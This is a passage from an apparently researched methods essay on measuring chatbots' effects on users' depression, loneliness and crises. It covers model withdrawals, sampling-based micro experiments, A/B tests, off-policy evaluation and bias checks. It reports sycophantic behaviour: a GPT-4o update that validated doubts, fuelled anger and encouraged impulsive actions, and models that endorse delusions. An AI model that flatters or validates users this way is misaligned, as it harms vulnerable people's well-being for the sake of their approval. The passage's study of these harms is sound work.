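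These studies mainly measure how people react to losing a model, not whether using it harmed them. A person may grieve for an AI companion that had been making them more isolated. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of successive GPT models, reported that no published study had yet measured the claims behind the #keep4o campaign.

### An analysis that a provider could run

Unlike researchers who rely on Reddit, a provider can follow the same people before and after it withdraws a model. No provider appears to have published such an analysis, but GPT-4o's history suggests how one could work.

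In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it within days only for paying users. Among people who had used GPT-4o regularly in July, OpenAI could compare how depression and loneliness had changed by November in paying and free users. It should group people by whether they were paying on 1 August, since the most attached free users may have subscribed afterwards to get the model back. Paying users also had higher limits on GPT-5, so the comparison would partly reflect those limits. To help test whether the two groups' trends were parallel, OpenAI could check whether depression and loneliness had changed similarly in both during the spring.

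The outcomes should again come from health records and a questionnaire sent to a random sample of both groups, not from chat text. The provider would also have to keep contacting people who had stopped using ChatGPT, because they may have reacted most strongly. The provider knows its own release plans, so it could send the first questionnaire months before announcing a withdrawal.

The timing of the first questionnaire matters because people react to announcements. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, and some users were building their own versions before it was withdrawn. Suppose these users' average depression score was 7.0 in December, 7.6 in early February and 7.2 in April, while similar users of other models stayed at 6.5. An analyst who used early February as the baseline would conclude that the retirement lowered depression by 0.4 points, even though depression had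 risen by 0.2 points since December.

Some users will also replace the lost model with a rival's companion. The provider should keep them in their original group, because dropping them would leave mostly people who coped well without a substitute. The result is then the effect of withdrawing the model when users have alternatives, which is what a company deciding on a withdrawal needs to know. If the questionnaire covers other chatbots, analysts can also estimate how much the withdrawal reduced companion use overall. They can't use the withdrawal as an instrument for companion use, however, because it also affects mood directly, through grief, and so fails the third condition.

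#### Separating grief from the effect of use

When a model is withdrawn, users' grief at losing it is the hardest effect to separate from the effects of no longer using it. Timing helps somewhat, since distress at a loss probably peaks early, while recovery from a harmful habit may take months. If average depression scores rose by 0.8 points in the first month, returned to their old level by the third and were 0.3 points below it by the ninth, the model might have been harming users. If scores stayed high, the cause could be either lasting grief or the loss of a model that had been helping.

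A better approach is to survey people who had not lost a model. The provider could compare people who joined ChatGPT in early May 2025, and had access to GPT-4o for about 90 days before GPT-5 replaced it, with people who joined in mid-August and had GPT-5 for their first 90 days. Both groups would answer the questionnaire at the end of their 90 days. Neither group would be missing GPT-4o, because the May group would still have it and the August group would never have used it.

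The two groups joined at different times of year, so the provider would need the same comparison from a year in which the model did not change. Suppose the May group averages 5.6 points for depression and the August group 5.1, while in the other year the averages were 5.4 and 5.2. The estimated effect of having GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o is

(5.1 − 5.6) − (5.2 − 5.4) = −0.3 points.

Grief over losing a model doesn't affect this estimate, but the estimate assumes that GPT-5's publicity did not attract a different kind of user. It also compares two models, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. It covers only the first 90 days, but the people most attached to GPT-4o may have used it for a year or more.

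Rare harms would be difficult to study even with a provider's data. In the companion example, detecting one extra crisis contact per 1,000 requires 86,000 people per group. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that only slightly more people than that still used GPT-4o daily before its retirement. The August 2025 replacement affected far more people, so it is the better opportunity to study rare harms.

A provider planning to retire another model could withdraw it from groups of users in stages, in random order. The provider could then compare users who had lost the model with those who still had it without assuming parallel trends, although the difference between them would still include the effect of grief at losing the model.

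## Can the randomness in a model's own replies serve as an experiment?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one, so a user who sends the same message twice may get two different replies. If one reply flatters the user and the other doesn't, the draw has randomly assigned a small treatment. Athey, Imbens and Ji call this a micro experiment, an experiment with one participant, and show how to average many of them even if no two users ever get the same reply.

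### Logging the reply that the user didn't see

Ordinary logs contain only the reply that each user saw. A lonely user who asks whether anyone could love them is more likely to get warm praise than someone asking about a spreadsheet, so users who saw flattery differ from those who didn't. Athey and colleagues add two entries to the log for each message: a reply that the user could have seen but did not, and the ratio of the two replies' probabilities. The analyst then takes four steps:

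1. Label both replies as flattering or neutral.
2. Keep only the pairs in which one reply flatters and the other doesn't.
3. Weight each user's outcome by 1/P, where P is the probability, within the pair, of the reply that the user saw.
4. Subtract the weighted average for neutral replies from the one for flattering replies.

Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies to each message, one flattering and one neutral, then picks one at random and records the probability of each. Five of its ten users are lonely, but the log doesn't show this. The system picks the flattering draft with probability 0.8 for the lonely users and 0.2 for the others. The next day, everyone rates their distress from 0 to 10. A flattering reply adds 1 point to the distress of any user who receives it.

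| Users | Probability of the flattering draft | Reply they saw | Distress | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lonely | 0.8 | Flattering | 7 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| 1 lonely | 0.8 | Neutral | 6 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| 1 other | 0.2 | Flattering | 3 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| 4 others | 0.2 | Neutral | 2 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |

Users who saw flattery average 6.2 and the rest average 2.8, a difference of 3.4 points. The weighted averages are

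flattering: (4 × 7 × 1.25 + 1 × 3 × 5) / 10 = 5.0

neutral: (1 × 6 × 5 + 4 × 2 × 1.25) / 10 = 4.0

and the difference is 1 point, the true effect. A real study would need far more than ten users, because luck would rarely divide so few people this neatly.

### Why hidden traits don't bias the result

The quantity that this procedure estimates is the conditional treatment-averaged causal effect:

τ = E[Y(flattering draft) − Y(neutral draft) | the two drafts differ in flattery].

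It is "conditional" because it covers only pairs in which one draft is flattering and the other neutral, and "treatment-averaged" because each pair of drafts is unique, so it averages over replies as well as users. When both drafts are equally likely, τ equals the average outcome among users who saw the flattering draft from such a pair minus the average among users who saw the neutral one.

Loneliness can affect what a user writes, which drafts the system produces, the probability of picking each draft and the user's distress. But once the analyst has accounted for the recorded probability, loneliness can't affect which draft the system randomly picks. The same is true of a divorce, a sleepless week or anything else nobody measured. An ordinary propensity score lacks this protection because analysts estimate it from whatever characteristics they have, whereas here the system records the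 probability it actually used.

The analysis has to exclude pairs in which both drafts are flattering or both are neutral. A user with two flattering drafts would have seen flattery whichever draft was shown, and comparing such users with those who had two neutral drafts brings the confounding back. Counting these pairs as zeros would dilute the estimate. If they make up 40% of all pairs, an effect of 1 point shrinks to 0.6.

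Athey and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real users. They calculate what different analyses would find, given unlimited data, in a mathematical model of people asked to fund loans. The system sends concrete requests to people who like concreteness, and those people would fund more loans anyway, so a simple regression overestimates the effect of the wording. Controlling for recorded preferences removes this bias unless the system also responds to an unrecorded trait. The estimate from pairs is correct in both cases. This confirms the logic, but how often a real chatbot's drafts differ in flattery still has to be measured.

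### Flattery and everything that comes with it

This model's flattering replies may also be longer, warmer and less accurate than its neutral ones, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. *Text-Transport* (2023) calls this the natural effect of a text feature, as opposed to its isolated effect, which is the effect when the rest of the text is held constant.

The natural effect is useful to a provider that could make its system always pick the less flattering of two drafts, but less useful for working out what to fix. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) gives the example of texts in which factual errors come with inflammatory language, so an estimate that ignores the overlap can't show which one needs attention. Telling a model not to flatter might also make it colder or more critical, so the provider would have to test that instruction separately.

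If enough pairs of replies differ in flattery but match in length, the analyst can use them to remove the contribution of length. But if the model's flattering replies are always longer, collecting more data from it won't separate the two. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) instead vary a chosen feature by altering a model's internal activity. They find that simple estimates can still be badly biased, because the feature remains entangled with the rest of the text's content.

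### Running the model again

Most chatbots write only one reply to each message, but for a sample of messages the provider can save the conversation up to that point and run the model again later to get a second reply, without the user noticing. Athey and colleagues suggest calculating P from the two replies' log-probabilities, which many models can return. That calculation is right for a system that chooses between two fixed drafts in proportion to their probabilities, but it is unnecessary when the two replies are independent draws. Suppose a model writes reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2. The chance of A first and B second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of B first and A second is also 0.16. Given that pair, either reply was equally likely to come first, so the analyst should compare the outcomes without weights.

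One extra draw leaves many messages unused. If a model flatters in 10% of its replies to a message, two draws differ only 18% of the time. With more reruns, the analyst can estimate the probability of flattery for every message and apply the weights to all those that could have received either kind of reply.

Athey and colleagues propose a stopping rule for the reruns. If the user saw a flattering reply, the analyst reruns the model until, say, five flattering replies have appeared. If this takes 17 reruns, the weight is 17/5 = 3.4. The average of this weight is exactly 1/P. A fixed number of reruns would give weights that are too large on average, because underestimating a small probability raises its inverse more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

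The reruns must use the same model version, instructions, memory and sampling settings as the original conversation. If they do, then among conversations where 30% of reruns flatter the user, about 30% of the original replies should have flattered the user too. Providers have kept most older models available but have withdrawn some, so it is safer to generate and save the reruns at the time of the original conversation.

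### One reply is a very small dose

The most concerning harms, such as dependence and depression, may take months to develop, and two trials suggest that the effects of single replies predict them poorly. In the British trial of warmer and colder models, Kirk and colleagues found that warmer models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more, out of 100, than colder ones did. After a month of daily conversations, people who had used the warmer models were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth made no significant difference to this inclination a month later. A study of individual replies could therefore detect the improvement in mood but miss the increased interest in AI companionship.

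The randomness in replies also averages out over time. Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a 30% chance of being flattering, and each user receives 1,000 replies in six months. Nearly everyone gets about 300 flattering replies, with a standard deviation of only 14, so there are no lightly flattered users to compare with heavily flattered ones. If each flattering reply adds 0.001 points to a user's PHQ-9 depression score, this chatbot raises scores by 0.3 points on average. With scores as spread out as in the American survey, detecting the effect from this chance variation would require about 1.7 million completed questionnaires. The provider would need only about 7,800 people in each group if it randomly assigned them to this chatbot or to one that never flatters.

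#### When one reply changes the next message

A flattering reply may lead a user to confide more, which may lead the model to flatter them more. The model still sampled the first reply at random, so analysts can compare what happened after flattering replies and after other replies, provided they don't adjust for anything the user wrote later. They can then estimate the total effect of one flattering reply, including its influence on the rest of the conversation, but not the effect of months of flattery.

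Health researchers face the same limit in micro-randomised trials. In such a trial, a phone app might, for example, repeatedly randomise whether to send a prompt. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) explains that these trials usually measure outcomes shortly after each randomisation. Long-term effects need a different estimand, which is the subject of *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025).

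Analysts could in principle look for users who received only neutral replies. But if half of all replies flatter, only about one 20-reply conversation in a million would contain no flattery, and it would need an enormous weight in the estimate. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) reports a related problem in training, where weights based on probability ratios varied so much over many turns that they destabilised a model's learning.

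#### Rare harms and rare replies

Measuring effects on rare outcomes requires enormous samples. Suppose 10 in a million users have a crisis contact in the week after a neutral reply, and 11 in a million after a flattering one. Detecting that difference would take about 165 million messages with each kind of reply, all linked to health records. A large provider has enough messages but probably can't link that many to health records.

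The method also fails when one kind of reply is nearly certain. A model might endorse a delusion in only one of 10,000 replies to a new user, which leaves very few cases to study. After weeks of shared delusion, nearly every reply might endorse it, so there are almost no neutral replies for comparison. Analysts usually have to exclude such messages, for instance those where the probability of flattery is below 5% or above 95%, and their results then don't apply to the excluded conversations. A system that always chooses the most likely next word produces no micro experiments.

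Randomness in replies therefore works best for studying frequent outcomes that follow soon after a reply, such as whether a user feels calmer that evening or decides to apologise to a friend. Even then, measuring these outcomes with a pop-up question could bias the results if users who received flattering replies were more willing to answer.

### The experiments that companies already run

Companies routinely assign whole models at random in A/B tests. Some users get a new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares what the two groups do. These randomised trials can last long enough for effects to build up. Their value as evidence of harm depends on what the company measures.

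OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a test that may have measured users' preferences correctly but did not measure their well-being. Before updating GPT-4o in April 2025, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The results were good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to four employees, users in the test had preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily.

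Users can prefer a model that leaves them slightly worse off. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a neutral model, a challenging one and a sycophantic one that affirmed their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those assigned to the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

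That difference is small, and the team had preregistered this measure as exploratory. Kirk and colleagues found no significant effect of warmer models on a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness, although warmth is not the same as agreement. Still, a company that relied on the brief comparison would have chosen the model that did worse in the longer trial.

If companies added questionnaires and, with consent, health records to their A/B tests, they could estimate a new version's effect on depression, loneliness or crisis contacts directly. Large companies have enough users to study fairly rare outcomes. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, and a new version raises this to 0.077%. To detect the increase, a test would need about 2.4 million people in each group, and each group would be 0.3% of the 800 million weekly users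 ChatGPT had at the time. If software identified the signs, its error rates would have to be the same for both versions.

#### Slower rollouts

A staged rollout gives a new version to more and more users. If the company chooses the order at random, people who are still waiting serve as a comparison group. OpenAI's April update reached everyone within two days, too fast for such a comparison to reveal a slow harm. The company saw by that Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and began a full rollback on Monday, but it based this decision on early usage and feedback, not on any measured change in users' mental health.

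A company could keep a random 1% of users on the previous version for three months after everyone else has moved to the new one. It could then detect harms that take weeks to appear, although by then most users would already have been exposed. A slower rollout would limit that exposure but delay any benefits, including safety improvements.

Unlike the trial by Zhao and colleagues, neither design compares using a chatbot with not using one.

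### Predicting the effect of a model that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation uses logs from one system to predict how another would perform. Its basic estimator weights each logged outcome by how much more or less likely the new system is to give the same reply:

predicted average = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ × (new probability of the reply / old probability of the reply).

Suppose the old model flatters half the time, and average distress is 5 after flattering replies and 4 after neutral ones. A new model would flatter 20% of the time. Each flattering reply in the log gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each neutral one gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The predicted average distress for the new model is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 4 = 4.2, compared with 4.5 for the old model.

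This calculation assumes that the new model's flattery affects people the same way the old model's does. Using the exact replies avoids the assumption but rarely works. If the new model is 10% less likely to choose each word of a 200-word reply, the ratio of its probability of giving the whole reply to the old model's is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids probabilities by matching the two models' replies on meaning, and combines a small number of human labels with automatic ratings. But a rater's opinion of a reply does not measure its effect on the user.

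*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied off-policy evaluation to a chatbot's choices of tools and conversational style. The team used features of the user and the message to estimate the old system's probability of making each choice, so the result could be biased if those features missed something that influenced the choices. The team also treated each turn separately and made no claim about long-term effects. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) addressed longer interactions by training a simulator on old logs and running the new model inside it. Such a simulator couldn't predict well-being if the logs contained no measure of it.

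Logs are harder to use when people choose their own model, because a user who picks a blunt model may also react differently to bluntness. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a small randomised experiment can solve this problem. The experiment shows how people respond to different replies when they haven't chosen the model. Researchers then run each model on saved messages and use the experiment's results to predict the outcomes of its replies. The large log only makes the estimates more precise.

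The proof covers single exchanges in which the model's reply depends only on recorded inputs and resembles some that people saw in the experiment. Under those conditions, a provider that had measured users' distress after individual replies could reject some harmful versions of the model before releasing them. It would still need a long A/B test for the versions that passed, because Jin and Syrgkanis's assumptions generally fail once a user and a model have influenced each other over repeated conversations.

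## How can a wrong estimate be detected?

Unless someone randomised the exposure, an estimate of a chatbot's effect depends on assumptions that may be false, and a wrong estimate looks just like a right one. Having millions of users doesn't solve this. Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on crisis contacts, but slightly more of its users are lonely than the default assistant's users. As a result, 5.25 per 1,000 of its users have a crisis contact within 90 days, compared with 5 per 1,000 for the default assistant. With 100,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.38 to 0.88 per 1,000, which includes the true value of zero. With 10 million in each group, it runs from 0.19 to 0.31, which excludes it.

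In the larger study, the p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this big) is less than one in a trillion. *p-Curve and p-Hacking in Observational Research* explains that when some bias remains, p-values approach zero as samples grow. A tiny p-value from a provider's logs is therefore poor evidence that the model caused the difference.

### Outcomes that a chatbot cannot change

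Researchers can detect bias by looking for an effect where none is possible. Suppose they follow 150,000 new users of each persona and count 900 crisis contacts among the companion's users and 750 among the assistant's, a risk ratio of 1.2. They repeat the analysis with first diagnoses of chronic lung disease as the outcome. This disease takes years to develop, so 90 days of conversation can't cause it. If the companion's users still have 15% more diagnoses, the groups must have differed from the start. For example, more of the companion's users may smoke, and whatever leads them to smoke may also explain their extra crises.

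Lung disease serves here as a negative control outcome. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) says that the exposure must not affect such an outcome, and that the outcome must share the sources of bias that threaten the main result. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the medical examples of hospital stays for injury in a study of flu vaccines and ingrown nails in a comparison of two blood thinners.

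Neither injuries nor ingrown nails would be a good test outcome for companion chatbots. A chatbot could affect injuries, because distressed users may injure themselves. It can't affect ingrown nails, but lonely people probably don't get more of them, so equal rates in the two groups wouldn't show that the groups were equally lonely. Even lung disease is imperfect, because a chatbot that urges users to see a doctor about a cough could increase diagnoses.

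A similar check works for a model that labels conversations. Researchers can paste identical user messages into transcripts from the companion and the assistant. If the model flags more of the messages as showing distress in the companion's transcripts, the chatbot's tone is affecting the labels.

Finding no effect on a negative control outcome is only weak reassurance. The study may have too few cases, two biases may cancel out, or the control may not share the bias that matters. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the main result's biases. Negative controls can also miss errors that pull estimates towards zero, such as random mislabelling. A positive control, where the effect is already known, is better for finding these errors. If an A/B test has shown that an update lengthens conversations, an analysis of ordinary logs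 should show longer conversations too.

### Use that begins too late to matter

Researchers can also keep the outcome and change the exposure. Someone who first opens the companion in July can't have had a crisis in March because of it. Researchers could therefore take people who started using either the companion or the assistant in July and compare the two groups' crisis rates from January to March, adjusting for the same characteristics as in the main study, measured before January. If the companion's future users had 18% more crises than the assistant's, a ratio of 1.2 in the main study would be unconvincing evidence that the companion causes crises.

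Starting to use an AI companion in July is a negative control exposure for a crisis in March, because it can't have caused the crisis. But a crisis in March may itself lead someone to seek a companion in July, so a raised ratio could come from reverse causation as well as from lasting differences between the groups. A ratio close to 1 is easier to interpret, since it suggests that neither problem is large.

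### Using many controls to measure bias

With many controls, researchers can estimate how large the bias tends to be. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* used 38 drugs that don't cause aortic aneurysms, including vitamin C and the antihistamine cetirizine. Without bias, the estimates for these drugs should differ from a ratio of 1 only by chance. In empirical calibration, a method from drug safety research, researchers measure how much such estimates differ from 1 and judge the main result against those differences.

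*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* gives the calculation. If b is the logarithm of the estimated ratio, s is its standard error, and the controls show biases with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

z = (b − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

A z above 1.96 is statistically significant by the usual two-sided standard. In the companion study, b is log 1.2 ≈ 0.18 and s is about 0.05, so z is 3.7 without calibration. Suppose that the average bias across 50 control outcomes is 0.05, with a standard deviation σ of 0.10. Calibration then reduces z to about 1.2 and the estimated ratio from 1.2 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.32) to 1.14 (0.92 to 1.42). More data would shrink s but not σ, so even unlimited users could not make this result significant.

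The calibrated interval assumes that the bias would be the same if the companion did have an effect. Researchers can test this with artificial outcomes, which they make by adding cases to a control outcome until its true ratio is, for example, 2.

Calibration can make a large difference even when the bias is small. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* tested 22 control outcomes, and 10 were statistically significant at a strict threshold that only about one in 160 should pass by chance. The typical bias was only about 6%. After calibration, none of the 22 controls and none of the eight skin diseases under study was significant. The researchers fitted the calibration to the same 22 controls, so the result for those controls is not an independent check.

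A good comparison group can make calibration almost unnecessary. *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis* compared two drugs for the same disease, and 91% to 96% of its control estimates had intervals that included 1. Without bias, 95% would be expected to, so calibration changed little. An active comparator, such as the default assistant, may help chatbot studies in the same way.

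Calibration also makes real harms harder to detect, and it works only if the controls are subject to the same biases as the main result. Such controls are harder to find for chatbots than for drugs. Drug researchers can learn what a drug does not affect from product labels, textbooks and years of case reports. With companion chatbots, the outcomes most closely tied to loneliness, such as poor sleep and heavy drinking, are also ones the chatbot might change, so they may be unsuitable as controls.

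### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

If researchers suspect that they have missed a confounder, they can calculate how strong it would need to be to explain their result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a simple measure of this, the E-value, in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A hidden confounder can't explain the whole association if its risk ratios with the exposure and the outcome are both below the E-value. If one is below the E-value, the other has to be above it for the confounder to explain the whole association.

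In the example of 10,000 users, heavy users were 1.93 times as likely as light users to become depressed. The E-value is 1.93 + √(1.93 × 0.93) ≈ 3.3. Loneliness was strong enough to explain the whole association, since it quadrupled the risk of depression and was 8.5 times as common among heavy users as among light ones.

Small effects are much easier to explain away. The companion study's ratio of 1.2 has an E-value of only 1.7. In the American survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily AI users had 29% higher odds of scoring 10 or more for depression. Because such scores were common, the odds ratio overstates the risk ratio, which is roughly its square root, 1.14. That gives an E-value of about 1.5. Insomnia or a recent job loss could easily be that strongly related to depression, but it is unknown whether either is also that strongly related to daily AI use.

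A high E-value does not rule out errors other than confounding. In the example of users who reached 100 sessions, the chatbot appeared to cut the risk of a crisis from 8.7% to 3.1%. The risk ratio, inverted so that it exceeds 1, is 2.8, which gives an E-value of 5.1. The result would seem very robust, although the apparent benefit came entirely from counting immortal time.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

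Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many analyses and reporting the most striking. For example, an analyst with three definitions of heavy use, four lengths of follow-up, two outcomes and three sets of characteristics to adjust for could run 72 different analyses. Even with no effect and no bias, about four of them should be significant at the 5% level. Readers can't reliably detect this from the pattern of p-values. *p-Curve and p-Hacking in Observational Research* found that selective analysis of observational data typically produces the same pattern that some researchers take as a sign of a true effect.

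Preregistration limits this freedom because researchers publish their protocol before the analysis and report any later departures from it. Usage logs usually exist before the study, however, so a provider could see the results before registering a protocol. It could reduce this risk by registering the protocol before anyone links the logs to health records, and by having an outside body hold the linked data.

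Researchers can also run all 72 analyses and publish every result. If the risk ratio ranges from 0.8 to 1.6, the conclusion depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original study's conclusion, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. Agreement between analyses does not rule out bias, however, because all 72 will omit loneliness if nobody measured it.

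### How often do emulated trials match real ones?

A more direct check is to compare an observational estimate with the result of a randomised trial of the same question. Researchers could make this comparison in the dispute over hormones and heart disease, but a single case can't show how often emulation works.

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated 32 drug trials using insurance records from three American databases. The team chose trials that seemed possible to imitate with those records, registered each protocol before comparing outcomes, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. A broader review by another team, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, BMJ, May 2026), collected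 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including many of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs.

| Emulations | Correlation with trials | Estimate within the trial's 95% interval | Difference small enough to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| The 16 closest to their trial's design | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| The other 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 69% |
| BMJ review, all 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
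| The 62 closest to their trial's design | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

The correlation measures whether emulations find larger effects where trials do. It can be high even if the emulations' estimates are consistently too high or too low. It was also sensitive to outliers in RCT-DUPLICATE, where removing one or two unusual pairs moved it to between 0.44 and 0.86. The team defined "close" emulation after seeing how the emulations had gone, so the contrast between the two groups of 16 may be exaggerated. The BMJ review found a similar pattern when it applied the criteria to a wider set of studies, which makes the contrast more credible.

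Adjustment brought the estimate for LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, much closer to the trial's result. The trial's hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.87, and the estimate from insurance records was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after it. The team also predicted the results of two trials that were still running, so it could not have adjusted the analysis to fit a known answer. Both predictions agreed with the trials, although one trial's interval, from 0.59 to 2.79, was so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

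On average, the emulations in the BMJ review gave ratios only 3% lower than the trials did, a difference that chance could explain. But 43 of the 106 individual estimates differed from their trial's by at least 20%. Some of that variation is random error in one or both studies. Even so, a ratio of 1.2 in a chatbot study is an effect about as large as the errors that emulations often make.

#### What predicted agreement

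In the BMJ review, emulations agreed less closely with trials when a treatment took a long time to work or when the records measured the outcome poorly. Agreement also tended to be worse when the mix of men and women differed greatly between the emulation and the trial. These analyses were exploratory, and the final model explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement. Emulations that relied on insurance claims alone tended to underestimate effects.

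The choice of comparison group contributed to some of the RCT-DUPLICATE failures. For three trials of diabetes drugs against a placebo, the team had to use patients on a much cheaper class of drugs in place of the placebo group. It expected bias because insurance records contain little about patients' wealth or social position. The hazard ratios were 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00 in the trials, which is essentially no effect, but 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81 in the emulations, all with intervals that excluded 1. Two of the three emulations still count as agreeing with their trials on every yes-or-no measure the project used, so the percentages in the table overstate the agreement. A comparison of paying chatbot users with free ones could be biased in the same way.

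RCT-DUPLICATE also provides a test of control outcomes. Of 35 controls with a known or expected result, 83% came out as expected. But passing did not guarantee the right answer. In IMPACT, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, the new treatment reduced flare-ups (ratio 0.85), while the emulation suggested that it increased them (1.13). The emulation's control outcome, pneumonia, showed no significant difference, as expected. One likely reason for the conflicting results is that the trial required patients to stop their existing treatment at the start, which can itself cause flare-ups. A control outcome can't detect this kind of difference between a trial and its emulation.

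When a trial is available, researchers may be able to learn why an observational estimate went wrong. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, compare the trial and observational estimates within groups of similar people to see where they differ most. If the cause is an unmeasured confounder, the gap should be largest among people whose exposure is hard to predict from their measured characteristics. If the cause is selection, the gap should be largest where it is hard to predict who stays in the study. For example, if a chatbot study disagreed with a trial mainly among users whose choice of persona was hard to predict, researchers should look for an unmeasured reason for that choice. The method was developed for medical decisions and its proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, so it can suggest a cause but not prove it.

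### From drugs to chatbots

Drug studies made up 93% of the pairs in the BMJ review, and the rest concerned surgery and medical devices. Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural interventions because they are often complex, dependent on context and hard to standardise or measure. A companion chatbot fits that description better than a drug does, so we can't assume the review's results apply to AI use.

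Exposure is easier to measure for chatbots than for drugs, because usage logs record it directly, while insurance records show only that a patient collected a drug. But doctors usually prescribe drugs for recorded medical reasons, whereas a person may open a companion chatbot because of a quarrel that appears in no record. Dependence and depression may also develop slowly, and slow effects were among those that emulations reproduced least well. The drug evidence is therefore most relevant to studies that compare two similar personas and take a fairly quick outcome from hospital records. It offers little support for studies that compare years of chatbot use with none and measure mood from text.

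AI researchers need benchmarks of their own. The trial that paid people to give up AI assistants could serve as one for studies of people who stop using them, but its interval for the drop in loneliness was so wide that many wrong estimates would fall within it. Providers could build better benchmarks from their A/B tests. Suppose a company gave a memory feature to a random half of some users, while other users could turn it on themselves. Analysts who hadn't seen the test's result could estimate the feature's effect from the users who chose it, then compare the two answers. Thirty such comparisons would show how often the company's adjustments work. The tests would need to measure well-being, because a method that correctly estimates a feature's effect on time spent chatting might still get its effect on depression wrong.

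### Causal claims without randomisation

Some researchers would not accept a causal claim from ordinary usage logs even after all these checks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reserves causal claims for randomised studies and lists usage logs among the sources that support only correlational claims. Its main reason is that people who adopt AI voluntarily differ from those who don't. When a trial is infeasible, it recommends the strongest available alternative, such as difference-in-differences, with an explicit discussion of its assumptions.

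Advocates of emulation think that if observational methods consistently match published trials and predict the results of ongoing ones, researchers can have more confidence in them where no trial exists. A presentation from Duke University (2022) quotes this reasoning from RCT-DUPLICATE, but also notes that emulating a hypothetical trial is a "fundamentally different task" from copying a real one. RCT-DUPLICATE could take its eligibility rules, comparison groups and outcomes from finished protocols. Researchers studying companions would have to choose these themselves, and would have no trial result to reveal a bad choice.

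The guidelines' caution is justified for most existing studies of AI use, which compare people who chose to use AI to different degrees. As a general rule, though, this caution overemphasises the source of the data. The logs of an A/B test record a randomised experiment, and logs of a sudden withdrawal can support a much stronger conclusion than a survey of heavy users.

A convincing causal claim doesn't always require randomisation. Smoking was shown to cause lung cancer without a trial that assigned people to smoke. Smokers' risk was around ten times that of non-smokers. A ratio of 10 has an E-value of 19.5, and no plausible hidden confounder is that strong. If a chatbot multiplied the risk of psychosis tenfold, careful observational studies could probably establish it. For a ratio of 1.2, a convincing claim would need support from several designs with different weaknesses, such as an emulated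 trial and a staged withdrawal.

A researcher could report that, among adults opening their first account, starting with the companion rather than the assistant caused an estimated one extra crisis contact per 1,000 people over 90 days, if the adjustments made the groups comparable. The report should add that a hidden confounder with risk ratios of about 1.7 could explain the whole difference. Critics could then name a candidate, such as loneliness, and measure it in a sample of users. Calling every such result a correlation would not remove these assumptions and could make them harder to see.

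## What changes when the harm is misinformation?

A chatbot can harm voters by giving them the wrong election date. The methods described so far still apply, but misinformation differs from depression in three ways. First, the outcome is a belief or a vote, which logs don't record. Second, the right comparison is with whatever the person would otherwise have read, which may also have been wrong. Third, the harm can reach people who have never used the model, because users repeat what they read.

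### Beliefs and votes

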